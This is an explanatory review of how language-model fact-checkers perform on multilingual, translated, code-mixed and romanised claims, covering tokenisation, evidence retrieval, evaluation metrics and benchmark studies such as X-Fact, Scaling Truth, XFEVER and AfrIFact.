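# How language model fact-checkers handle multilingual, translated and code-mixed claims

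## How claim verification works and where language enters

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual statement is true, usually by comparing it with reliable documents. It exists because professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with the claims in circulation. Large language models now do much of the work. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers on such systems and describes a chain of tasks: detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, verifying the claim against it, and explaining the result. The verifier takes a claim, with or without evidence, and returns a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

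Most research on claim verification has used English, according to *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025). The exceptions tend to cover other large languages. For example, the multilingual tasks in this year's CheckThat! Lab, a long-running competition for fact-checking systems, are in Arabic, English, German, French and Spanish (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026). People ask questions in many more languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 countries and territories in which 10% of adults use an AI chatbot for news every week, and chatbots answer in whatever language people use.

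### One claim, from post to verdict

A fact-checking system might receive the post "My aunt is a nurse and she says hot salt water cures dengue, share before they delete this!!" It first has to reduce the post to its checkable claim, "Drinking hot salt water cures dengue", a step that researchers call claim normalisation. If a post said "helps with" and the model changed it to "cures", every later step would check the wrong claim. Vykopal and colleagues report that models also mistake sarcasm and rhetorical questions for claims, and that normalisation is often unstable in languages such as Telugu when the prompt contains no worked examples.

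Language enters even before this, when a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, which range from fragments of a character to whole common words. The mean number of tokens per word is called the language's fertility. For English, six models in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) needed between 1.26 and 1.37 tokens per word. The worst of them needed 7.80 for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and 3.58 for Turkish. The two languages build words in the same way, so grammar alone cannot explain the difference. Bangla, Hindi and Urdu can easily take three to five times as many tokens as English, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The extra tokens make each check slower and more expensive, and they leave less room for evidence in the amount of text the model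 can process at once.

Sometimes a tokeniser splits words into many pieces for an almost trivial reason. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokeniser that stayed near 4.4 tokens per Nepali word however much Nepali text its builders added. A splitting rule inherited from the older model GPT-2 did not count vowel signs in the Devanagari script as letters, so it broke words at every one.

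It is harder to show that more tokens lead to worse answers. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fertility (the average number of tokens per word) with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 pairings of model and subject, but only 12 of the 50 slopes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Languages with high fertility also have little training text, and the study does not separate the two effects. Its results suggest that token counts are only part of the explanation. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 share a base model and split words the same way, yet R1 trailed its English score by 22.9 points across the African languages, while V3 trailed its own by 34.4.

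The system then searches for evidence. A health authority's page stating that dengue has no specific cure would settle the example, and such pages are easy to find in English. Fewer exist in Wolof, so the system may have to match a Wolof claim to a page in another language. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of search, evidence selection and verification in ten African languages and English. Even the best search models tested had poor retrieval scores, which measure how high the right documents rank, when matching across languages.

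Missing evidence in one language may harm claim verification less than evidence that conflicts between languages. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) tested eight models in five languages with questions built from Wikipedia. When one language edition lacked a fact, the models generally used the other edition, whatever the language of the question. When two editions disagreed, the models tended to favour the one in the language of the question. A verifier could therefore give a Hindi claim and its English equivalent different verdicts even if it interpreted both correctly.

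Once the verifier has a claim and evidence, it must decide whether the evidence supports the claim. The language of the evidence affects this step too. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) asked five models the same questions about the same articles across 18 languages. Using Portuguese as the baseline for a well-resourced language other than English, they found a further average loss of 0.016 on their quality score (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.020).

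The last step is to assign a label, and how reliably this works depends partly on how the developers built the verifier. A fine-tuned verifier is a model trained further on labelled claims for this one task. A prompted verifier is a general language model instructed, with few or no examples, to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A prompted verifier needs no labelled claims, which makes it attractive for languages that have none, but an instruction alone does not guarantee that it will answer with one of the three labels. Given the dengue claim in Hindi, it may produce a paragraph of health advice or the Hindi word for "wrong", and a scoring script that searches for "refuted" will count either answer as an error.

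Failures of this kind are more common outside English. *IndicIFEval* (2026) found that models follow even simple, mechanically checkable instructions less well in 14 Indian languages than in English, though Hindi comes close and larger models narrow the gap. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which covers 30 languages, also reports fragile formatting and large gaps in low-resource ones. One remedy is to keep the instruction in English and leave the claim in its own language. *MaXIFE* (2025) found that this helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, in medium- and low-resource languages but not in high-resource ones. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varies the languages of the instruction, the content and the response independently. When a test translates both the prompt and the claim, a drop in accuracy may come from either change.

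Vykopal and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually does better than prompting in low-resource languages. Azime and colleagues found that adding a few examples to the prompt raised one model's performance by up to 43%, and that fine-tuning raised fact-checking accuracy by up to 26%. But fine-tuning needs labelled claims, which are scarcest in the languages that most need the improvement.

### Checking from memory and checking with evidence

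Some verifiers judge a claim from memory, using only what the model learned in training. Testing them this way doesn't measure how well they read documents, and the results depend heavily on which facts the model can produce in the language of the claim. Other verifiers are given evidence. In many experiments this is gold evidence, which annotators or fact-checkers have already chosen, so the test doesn't measure how well the verifier searches.

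A language model cannot always recall in one language a fact it learned in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers kept all Persian mentions of certain entities out of one stage of training, then asked the model about those entities in Persian. Its transfer score for facts it had learned from English text was 39.9%.

Current models do not always perform better in English than in other languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and paired each with an English translation. Most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better on the English version: Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.0% in English and 34.7% in the original languages. The four commercial models did better in the original languages, where the best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 79.7%, compared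 with 71.2% in English. Translation errors may explain some of this difference, since a model produced the English versions and not all of them were checked. Every model was weaker on local knowledge. The commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about the same regions.

A model that answers wrongly from memory may still encode the fact. Ahmad and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and compared each model's verdicts with those of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. English scored 0.046 higher than the other languages on average. They attribute 0.026 of that gap to weaker encoding of the claim's truth and 0.021 to failure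 to express what the activations encode (the parts are rounded). Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain such gaps differently in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*. They argue that earlier work assumed a steady error caused by missing knowledge and overlooked variance. For example, a model asked in Hindi for the founding year of an organisation may give a different answer each time. If they are right, asking several times and pooling the answers should recover part of the loss.

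### The forms a claim can take

A low-resource language is one with little text and few labelled datasets for training models, such as Tigrinya or Wolof. Even a widely spoken language can be low-resource. Swahili has many millions of speakers but is among the ten African languages that Azime and colleagues call under-resourced. A translated claim is one that was first made in another language. Researchers sometimes translate claims when they build a dataset, as with the Telugu half of *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*. Translation can also happen during checking, when either a separate system first translates the claim into English (pre-translation) or the verifying model does the translation itself (self-translation).

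Code-mixed claims combine two or more languages in one post or sentence. Researchers summarise the proportions with a code-mixing index. Romanised claims use Latin letters for a language that has its own script. Claims are often both code-mixed and romanised, since people who mix Hindi with English tend to type both languages on the same keyboard. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of claim | The dengue claim in that form |
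|---|---|
| Low-resource (Swahili) | Kunywa maji moto yenye chumvi huponya homa ya dengue. |
| Translated (from Hindi, by a clumsy system) | By drinking hot salt water dengue becomes fine. |
| Code-mixed (Hindi and English) | Hot salt water peene se dengue cure ho jata hai. |
| Romanised (Hindi) | Garam namak wala paani peene se dengue theek ho jata hai. |

Romanised Hindi has no settled spelling. "Theek" may appear as "thik" or "teek", and the tokeniser receives a different string for each variant. The translated version also uses "becomes fine", which is vaguer than "cures", so a verifier might reasonably treat it as a different claim.

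### Accuracy, macro-F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of claims for which the verifier returns the correct label. It is simple to interpret but easily inflated when most claims have the same label. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are false, five are true and five lack evidence. A verifier that labels every claim "refuted" reaches 90% accuracy without checking any of them.

Macro-F1 guards against this. For each label it takes precision (how many of the claims given that label deserved it) and recall (how many of the claims that deserved the label got it) and combines them:

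F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The verifier that always outputs "refuted" has an F1 of 0.95 on that label and zero on the other two, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.32.

The chance level is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 33% when three labels are equally common. In AfrIFact, annotators wrote equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims for each document, so an accuracy of 40% there is barely better than guessing.

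Results from other datasets need more careful interpretation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four European languages. The data contained no supported claims, and Shah computed accuracy only on the refuted ones. On that measure, a verifier that always answers "refuted" scores 100%, and one that picks at random among the four available labels scores 25%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.9% in Romanian with gold evidence, which is worse than random and means that the model systematically failed to answer "refuted" when it should have.

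### Language gap and attack loss

A verifier can do badly in a language in two ways. It may make more mistakes on ordinary claims, or it may be easier to push into a mistake. To test the second, researchers apply a perturbation, a change to the claim or its evidence such as a misspelling, a paraphrase or a planted falsehood, a practice that grew up largely on English data. Each kind of failure has its own measure:

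Language gap = accuracy in English − accuracy in the other language, with nothing attacked or damaged

Attack loss = accuracy before the perturbation − accuracy after it, within one language

A parallel test measures the language gap most cleanly because it uses the same claims in every language, so only the language changes. Comparing a verifier's attack loss in one language with its attack loss in English then shows whether that language makes it easier to fool. The two verifiers below and all their numbers are invented (accuracy in %, differences in points).

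| | English, before → after attack | Swahili, before → after attack | Language gap | Attack loss, English | Attack loss, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 85 → 70 | 60 → 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Verifier B | 85 → 70 | 83 → 48 | 2 | 15 | 35 |

Verifier A is much less accurate in Swahili than in English, but the attack lowers its accuracy no more in Swahili. Verifier B would pass any ordinary test of multilingual accuracy, but the attack lowers its accuracy more than twice as much in Swahili as in English. Their Swahili accuracies after the attack are similar, at 45% and 48%, but A needs better Swahili and B needs protection against the attack. The following sections therefore treat accuracy in a language separately from vulnerability to attack in that language.

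Attack loss can mislead when a verifier's accuracy is already near chance. A verifier that scores 36% on three balanced labels is barely better than guessing, so an attack may not lower its accuracy much further. A small loss in that case doesn't show that the verifier is robust, and reports should therefore give the accuracy before the attack alongside the loss.

Shah's results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the language gap and the attack loss can favor different languages. With gold evidence, the model's accuracy was 80.0% in English and 70.5% in German, a language gap of 9.5 points. Shah then altered details in the evidence sentences most similar to the claim. Under the heavier version of this edit, accuracy fell to 16.8% in English, an attack loss of 63.2 points, and to 24.2% in German, a loss of 46.3 points. German lost less than English on this edit, although Shah summarizes the results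 as showing larger losses in languages with fewer resources. Romanian started at 17.9%, so it could not have lost more than 17.9 points under any edit.

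## Tests on fact-checked claims collected in many languages

The simplest way to compare a verifier across languages is to test it on claims that professional fact-checkers have already rated. Hundreds of organisations publish rated claims in their own languages, and many tag their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format that lets search engines read the claim and its rating. Researchers download the claims, ask a model for a verdict on each one, and compare how often it matches the fact-checker's verdict in each language.

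These tests use real claims and can cover languages for which nobody has written a test by hand. But the claims differ between languages, so a model may score lower in Polish than in English simply because the Polish claims were harder. The tests also don't alter the claims, so they can't measure attack loss and at best measure the language gap.

### X-Fact and its three test sets

*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) was the largest public multilingual dataset of fact-checked claims when it was released, with 31,189 short claims in 25 languages. Gupta and Srikumar left out fact-checking sites that publish in English because earlier datasets covered them. Each remaining site had its own rating scale, so they translated the ratings and mapped them by hand to seven labels: five steps from "true" to "false", one for claims that are hard to verify, and one for everything else. They also dropped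 54 sites where a single label made up more than 80% of the ratings.

The dataset has three test sets. The first uses the same languages and sites as the training data, the second uses the same languages but new sites, and the third uses languages not in the training data. Gupta and Srikumar fine-tuned mBERT, an early multilingual model, and gave it Google search snippets as evidence. Four years later, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with newer models in *When Scale Meets Diversity*. The table gives macro-F1 in % for fine-tuned verifiers that received both claim and evidence.

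| Verifier | Same languages, same sites | Same languages, new sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 6.9 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| mBERT (with details such as claimant and date) | 41.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 |
| mT5 | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| XLM-R | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 15.1 | 15.4 |

mBERT lost 26.5 points when only the websites changed and the languages stayed the same. On new languages it lost 25.9. XLM-R lost 10.1 points on new sites and 14.5 on new languages. Most of what looks like a failure to transfer between languages is therefore probably a failure to transfer between fact-checking sites, each of which picks its own kind of claim and rates it in its own way.

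mBERT had also learned to guess from wording. Without any evidence it still scored 38.2 on the first test set, and with random snippets it scored 37.5. The real snippets were often little help: Gupta and Srikumar read those for 100 Hindi claims and found that only 45% contained enough information to decide the claim, although the full web pages would have sufficed for 83%.

The poor result for Qwen is harder to explain. XLM-R has 270 million parameters and Qwen 7 billion, yet none of the three larger models that Shcharbakova and colleagues tested exceeded 16.9 in any configuration. A prompted verifier has little chance to learn each site's conventions for separating "mostly false" from "partly true", but the larger models did almost as badly after fine-tuning on the same claims. All three are small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of how today's leading systems would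 perform. X-Fact is still in use, for example in *SEEK* (2026), which proposes a way of extracting evidence for multilingual fact-checking.

### Accuracy and unanswered claims in 47 languages

X-Fact tests mostly measure how well a fine-tuned verifier learns a rating scale. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) set out to imitate a chatbot user asking the simpler question of whether a post is true. They collected 302,288 claims through Google's fact-check search tool, removed duplicates, and kept only those rated simply "true" or "false", which left 125,215 false claims and 12,178 true ones. From these they drew 5,000 claims, 2,967 of them false, in 47 languages and from 174 fact-checking organisations.

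The study tested nine models, all now old: Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models received no evidence, so the study measures checking from memory. Three of the four prompts added a short question such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. The fourth was a long English instruction to act as a professional fact-checker, and o1-preview received only this prompt. For the three short prompts, two people read each answer, in English translation where necessary, and marked it "true", "false" or "other". "Other" covered every answer without a clear verdict, including "likely true".

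This gives two main measures:

Selective accuracy = correct verdicts / clear verdicts

Certainty rate = clear verdicts / all claims

Multiplying the share of claims the model answered by its accuracy on those claims gives the share of all claims it judged correctly. The study also reports "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts an unanswered claim as a success, so a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%.

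Selective accuracy varied little by language. Averaged over the three short prompts, it was significantly lower on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones, by up to 4.3 points. Certainty varied much more. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts of clear verdicts on claims in the four most common languages, excluding o1-preview.

| Language | Claims | Clear verdicts, eight models | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
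|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,769 | 67% | 48% | 79% |
| Portuguese | 734 | 58% | 27% | 82% |
| Spanish | 525 | 46% | 22% | 68% |
| Hindi | 399 | 30% | 19% | 45% |

Selective accuracy was also slightly lower in Hindi, so the share of claims the models judged correctly was less than half as large in Hindi as in English. Someone asking in Hindi would usually have received no clear answer, which is less dangerous than a wrong one but leaves the rumour unchecked. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because machine translation can turn a firm Hindi answer into a vague English one before anyone marks it.

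Qazi and colleagues also compared claims about the Global North with claims about the Global South. Two annotators sorted the claims, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each group, half of them true and half false. Selective accuracy was 6.2 to 12.1 points lower on Global South claims for five of the models, including o1-preview. For GPT-4o it was 3.9 points lower, which was not statistically significant, but the model gave a clear verdict on 509 of the Northern claims and only 224 of the Southern ones. Mistral 7B gave nearly the same number of clear verdicts for each group, 984 and 979.

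The regional result is stronger evidence than the language result because the two samples had the same mix of labels. The two gaps may still partly reflect the same weakness. A claim in Hindi is nearly always about India, so a model that knows little about Indian politics will do poorly on Hindi claims even if it reads the language well.

### Small models answered more and got more wrong

The study's main finding is that Llama 2 7B was more confident than GPT-4o but less accurate when it gave a verdict. With the fact-checker prompt, Llama gave a clear verdict on 4,417 of the 5,000 claims, and around 60% of those verdicts were correct (its selective accuracy). GPT-4o gave one on only 1,924, with selective accuracy of up to 89%. Llama therefore gave roughly 2,650 correct and 1,770 wrong verdicts, and GPT-4o 1,710 correct and 210 wrong. Llama got more claims right because it answered more of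 them, but it also gave about eight times as many wrong verdicts. It did no better than a verifier that always answered "false", which would have been right on 2,967 claims.

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overrate themselves the most. On Portuguese claims, for example, Llama 2 7B gave three times as many clear verdicts as GPT-4, but only 63% of them were right, compared with 81% of GPT-4's. The researchers worry that poorer organisations will use the small models because they are cheap, and so get the most overconfident verdicts.

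The practical warning is sound, but the certainty rate is a rough measure of confidence. It depends heavily on the prompt. Mistral 7B gave clear verdicts on 40% of claims when asked whether they were false, and on 98% with the fact-checker prompt. It also depends on training, since a company that teaches its model to say it has no access to current news will lower the rate without changing what the model knows. The pattern also does not always hold as models get larger. o1-preview had a selective accuracy of 84% and a certainty rate of 72%, so it was correct on about 60% of all claims. That was far more than GPT-4o, but o1-preview cost 40 times as much, at $88.75 per 1,000 claims.

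### What GPT-4o's unanswered claims do to its accuracy

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They extended X-Fact to 61,514 claims in 30 languages by adding newer ClaimReview data, including claims in English. Of these claims, 23,215 are in English and 118 are in Khmer. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filter out claims that made no sense without an image or video, then asked five models, again without evidence, to label the rest "true", "false" or "no verdict".

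GPT-4o came first with an accuracy of 73.31%, but it returned "no verdict" on 43.02% of the claims. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy can only refer to the claims it did judge. If the same holds for the other models, the results over all claims look like this:

| Model | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | No verdict | Correct, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
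| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.4% | 16.6% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o falls from first place to third when the models are ranked by the number of claims they judged correctly. If a coin toss had settled every claim that a model left open, GPT-4o would have reached 63% and GPT-3.5 would have led with 66%. A newsroom that passes unanswered claims to a human might still prefer GPT-4o because it was wrong least often, but a platform that needs a label on every post would not. GPT-4o's 73% accuracy covers only the claims it judged, which are probably the easier ones, so it would likely be less accurate on the rest.

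Saju and colleagues treat 50% as the chance level, which is too low a baseline for judging the models. They counted "partly true/misleading" claims as false. That label and "false" make up 62% of the claims in X-Fact's training data, even without "mostly false", so a verifier that always answered "false" would have beaten Mixtral and the larger Llama on X-Fact.

GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of claims in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but only 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. The amount of training text can't fully explain these differences, since Arabic has far more speakers than Dutch and a large presence online.

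Saju and colleagues then fitted a regression that controlled for other features of the claims, such as their age and the fact-checkers' label. The odds of a correct verdict were 0.43 times the English odds in Arabic, 0.50 times in Italian and 0.58 times in Polish. If GPT-3.5 judged 75% of English claims correctly, for example, an odds ratio of 0.43 would mean about 56% for comparable Arabic claims. These ratios are better evidence of a language effect than the raw error rates, but only if the claims treated as comparable really are.

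### How label counts alone create a gap

EuroVerdict, a collection of fact-checks in eight European languages, shows how misleading it can be to compare raw scores across languages. Shah took 190 claims per language from it. Almost all the English claims are labelled "refuted", but only slightly more than half of the German ones are. A verifier that answers "refuted" to everything would therefore be correct far more often in English than in German.

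| Language | Refuted | Other labels | Accuracy of always answering "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 181 | 9 | 95% |
| Romanian | 171 | 19 | 90% |
| Greek | 161 | 29 | 85% |
| German | 109 | 81 | 57% |

This verifier treats all four languages identically, yet it scores 38 points lower in German than in English. Someone who saw only the accuracies might wrongly conclude that it had trouble with German and read Romanian rather well. A verifier that never answered "refuted" could score at most 5% in English and 43% in German, so it could appear to be much better at German.

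Real verifiers have milder versions of these tendencies, so part of any measured gap between languages may come from differences in the mix of labels. Macro-F1 only reduces this problem. If the other labels are merged into one, the verifier that always answers "refuted" gets a macro-F1 of 49% in English and 36% in German. Balanced accuracy is a better correction. It averages the share of correct verdicts within each label, so the same verifier scores 50% in every language.

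The problem may affect Shah's own results. Shah reports scoring only the refuted claims, which would remove the effect of the label mix. But Llama 3.1 8B's gold-evidence scores correspond to 152 of 190 claims in English and 134 of 190 in German. Neither score matches a whole number of refuted claims, of which there are 181 in English and 109 in German. If Shah scored all 190 claims against their own labels, the comparison between English and German partly reflects their different label counts.

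Qazi and colleagues tried to avoid this by drawing equal numbers of true and false claims in each language. When a language had too few true claims, they added false ones instead, and they do not report the resulting mix for each language. They did, however, use balanced accuracy to check their ranking of the models.

### Topics, countries and claims seen in training

Even if every language had the same mix of labels, the claims would not be equally hard. Saju and colleagues give the example of a German claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and must therefore come from a laboratory. All five models correctly answered "false". Another of the paper's examples is a true Serbian claim that the country's agricultural exports in the first months of 2011 were 40% higher than a year before. Only Mixtral got it right. GPT-4o and the larger Llama gave no verdict, and GPT-3.5 and the smaller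 Llama answered "false".

The amount written about each topic probably explains that better than the Serbian language does. Fact-checkers around the world debunked coronavirus rumours, while few people outside Serbia wrote about its 2011 farm exports. Overall, GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment but on 21.9% of those about health, which fits this explanation. Its error rate reached 67.6% on older Serbian economic claims stated as facts and fell to 5.2% on recent German health claims phrased as opinions.

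The finding in the study's title may have a similar cause. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on those expressed as opinions, with GPT-4o scoring 64.8% and 78.8%. But GPT-3.5 labelled the claims, and it labelled the one about HIV in the coronavirus an opinion. The researchers checked 50 of its labels and accepted 48, which suggests a loose definition of "opinion". The "opinions" may include many well-known rumours, and the "facts" may include many obscure statistics.

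The topics of the claims can also lower a model's score in English. Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024) used X-Fact to compare ways of translating claims in *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*. They found that Llama 3.1 405B scored 33.5% in English and 36.0% in Slavic languages, and they suspect that their English claims were more political and more specialised.

Fact-checks in one language can also come from several countries. English ones come from India and South Africa as well as the United States, and Portuguese ones come from both Brazil and Portugal. A model may do well on American claims in English and badly on Indian claims in English, so its average score for English will depend on how many of each the researchers collected. Comparing claims from Brazil with claims from Portugal, or Indian claims in English with Indian claims in Hindi, would help separate the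 effects of country and language.

Fact-checks are public web pages, so a model's training data may also include a claim from 2019 and its verdict. Singhal and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their scores. The effect may differ across languages, because a model is more likely to have memorized a widely copied English fact-check than a Georgian one that appeared on a single site.

Comparing claims from before and after a model's training cut-off should reveal the effect, but the two large studies found opposite results. Qazi and colleagues found lower selective accuracy on later claims. Saju and colleagues found that most models did better on later claims, with GPT-3.5's score rising from 66.05% to 79.75% and GPT-4o's from 72.57% to 80.45%. One possible reason is again the mix of claims. Qazi and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims in their later set, while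 most of Saju and colleagues' later claims came from a different source than their earlier ones.

Saju and colleagues followed this up with claims dated between August 2024 and February 2025. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims about events after its training cut-off, and 83.5% of those verdicts were correct. It could not have learned about these events from its original training data, so the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model later, or that models judge claims partly by tone and plausibility. If models do judge by tone, the gap between languages may partly reflect the tone of rumours in each language, and models could miss false claims written in sober prose. Testing this would require rewriting the claims, which neither study did.

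### Rating scales that do not match

The fact-checkers' verdicts vary as well. One Brazilian claim in X-Fact is that social security takes up 57% of the national budget. The site that checked it rated it "exagerado" (exaggerated), which Gupta and Srikumar converted to "partly true". Saju and colleagues adopted rules that count partly true claims as false, so a model that answers "true" is marked wrong. Qazi and colleagues excluded claims with intermediate ratings.

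The choice affects the results because claims rated between true and false are harder to judge. In the regression by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict were half as high for "partly true/misleading" claims as for false ones. A language whose fact-checkers often rate claims "exaggerated" will therefore look harder than one whose fact-checkers mostly debunk hoaxes. Researchers also can't easily separate the effect of a language from the effect of its fact-checkers. Gupta and Srikumar report that they started with 85 sites and removed 54 whose ratings were too uniform, which would leave at most 31 sites for 25 languages. Many of those languages probably depend on a single site, so the habits of that site's editors affect the language's score.

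## Tests that put the same claim in different languages

A parallel test uses the same topics, mix of labels and rating scale in every language, which removes most of the differences that complicate comparisons between collections of real fact-checks. When accuracy is lower in one language, the cause has to be either the language or the translation.

Parallel tests also let researchers compare verdicts claim by claim, which can reveal disagreements that average scores don't show. For example, a verifier might score 80% in both English and French but still give many claims different verdicts in the two languages.

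### What translation can change

Several parallel tests start from FEVER, an English dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia. *XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) translated FEVER's claims and evidence into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese with the translation service DeepL, and kept the English labels. Those labels remain correct only if the translation preserves the relationship between claim and evidence.

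One of their own examples shows how that can go wrong. In the English evidence, Roman Atwood is best known for his vlogs (video diaries), but in the Japanese and Chinese versions he is best known for his blogs. The example's claim, that Atwood is a content creator, is still true of a blogger. A claim that he makes videos would have lost its support, and a verifier that labelled it unsupported would have been marked wrong.

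*XFEVER* translates the evidence along with the claims. The Czech dataset in *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022) instead pairs machine-translated claims with articles from Czech Wikipedia. The evidence is ordinary Czech, but the Czech article may lack the sentence that supported or refuted the claim in English. According to the paper, even when the opening summaries of two articles match, their individual sentences may not. A verifier could therefore be marked wrong for correctly answering "not enough information" about the Czech text.

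Neither method changes what the claims are about. A FEVER claim in Amharic tests whether a verifier can read Amharic, but it is still about a subject that English Wikipedia covers, such as an American video blogger. The rumours that Amharic speakers share are more likely to concern Ethiopian politics. Since Romanou and colleagues found that models do worse on local facts, a parallel test built from English material probably underestimates how often a verifier would fail on those rumours.

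### Small gaps in well-resourced languages

The *XFEVER* test set has 11,710 claim-evidence pairs. Each claim needs only one sentence of evidence, which the verifier receives as gold evidence. Always answering "refuted" would give 37.2% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy (%) of three fine-tuned verifiers. RoBERTa-large was pretrained on English text only, and XLM-R-large on text in 100 languages.

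| Verifier and the claims used to fine-tune it | English | Spanish | French | Indonesian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, English claims | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.2 | 54.3 | 39.0 | 37.5 |
| XLM-R-large, English claims | 89.5 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| XLM-R-large, claims in all six languages | 89.7 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.0 |

RoBERTa did no better than guessing in Chinese. XLM-R scored only 7.5 points lower in Japanese than in English, even though it was trained on no labelled Japanese claims. Training on machine-translated claims reduced that gap to 1.6 points. For languages with plenty of text and good translation software, inexpensive training data therefore closes most of the gap on this simple task.

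The verifier's confidence was less reliable outside English, which matters if a newsroom only sends uncertain claims to a human. Chang and colleagues measured this by sorting verdicts into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

Expected calibration error = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

For XLM-R fine-tuned on English claims, the error was 8.8 points in English and 15.1 in Japanese. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of the same claim in two languages, adding a penalty when its probabilities for the three labels differed between the languages. With one version of this penalty, the error fell to 2.6 points in English and 3.1 in Japanese. Accuracy hardly changed, because the penalty mainly discourages extreme probabilities.

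To check whether machine translation had distorted the results, the researchers had professional translators redo 600 of the pairs. Average accuracy on the human and machine versions differed by less than one point. The two XLM-R verifiers did better on the human Japanese translations, by 2.4 and 1.5 points, but those gaps amount to only 14 and nine verdicts out of 600. This is good evidence that DeepL distorted the results little in these five languages, but weak evidence about machine translation into Wolof or Tigrinya.

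In *Poly-FEVER*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added languages with much less text, including Amharic, Georgian and Tamil. They took 77,973 claims from FEVER and two English datasets on climate and science, kept only those labelled true or false, and translated them into ten other languages with Google's translation service. They rejected DeepL because it changed verb tenses and scrambled word order in their trials, though Chang and colleagues credit it with accurate translations. Coauthors reviewed a selection of the claims, and a GPT-based metric scored 5% of them.

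*Poly-FEVER* gives models no evidence in its main test, so it measures how well they check claims from memory. It tested ChatGPT, three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, all now old. Zhang and colleagues report that a claim's topic and the amount of web material about it both influence how often models get the claim wrong. A parallel test keeps the topic constant, but it can't equalise the amount written about it in each language. A model may therefore fail on a Georgian claim because its training data included little about the subject in Georgian, even if it interprets the sentence correctly.

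The researchers also found that models did worse when the prompt and the claim were in different languages, so they translated the prompt as well. In *MaXIFE*, however, English instructions helped GPT-3.5 Turbo in languages with less text. The tasks differ, but because the results disagree, a parallel test should report the language of its instructions.

### Human translations into ten African languages

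Azime and colleagues had people translate the health claims in *AfrIFact* (2026). They selected 93 documents from the World Health Organization's website, leaving out short-term reports that would soon go out of date. Annotators wrote 848 claims in English about these documents and marked the sentences that supported or refuted each one. GPT-4.1 had generated questions to help the annotators focus on important points.

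Native speakers then translated the claims into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and human translators produced the documents in each language. An automatic metric flagged weak translations, which translators and coordinators corrected or marked as poor. The translations should therefore be much better than machine translations, but the claims still come from English documents.

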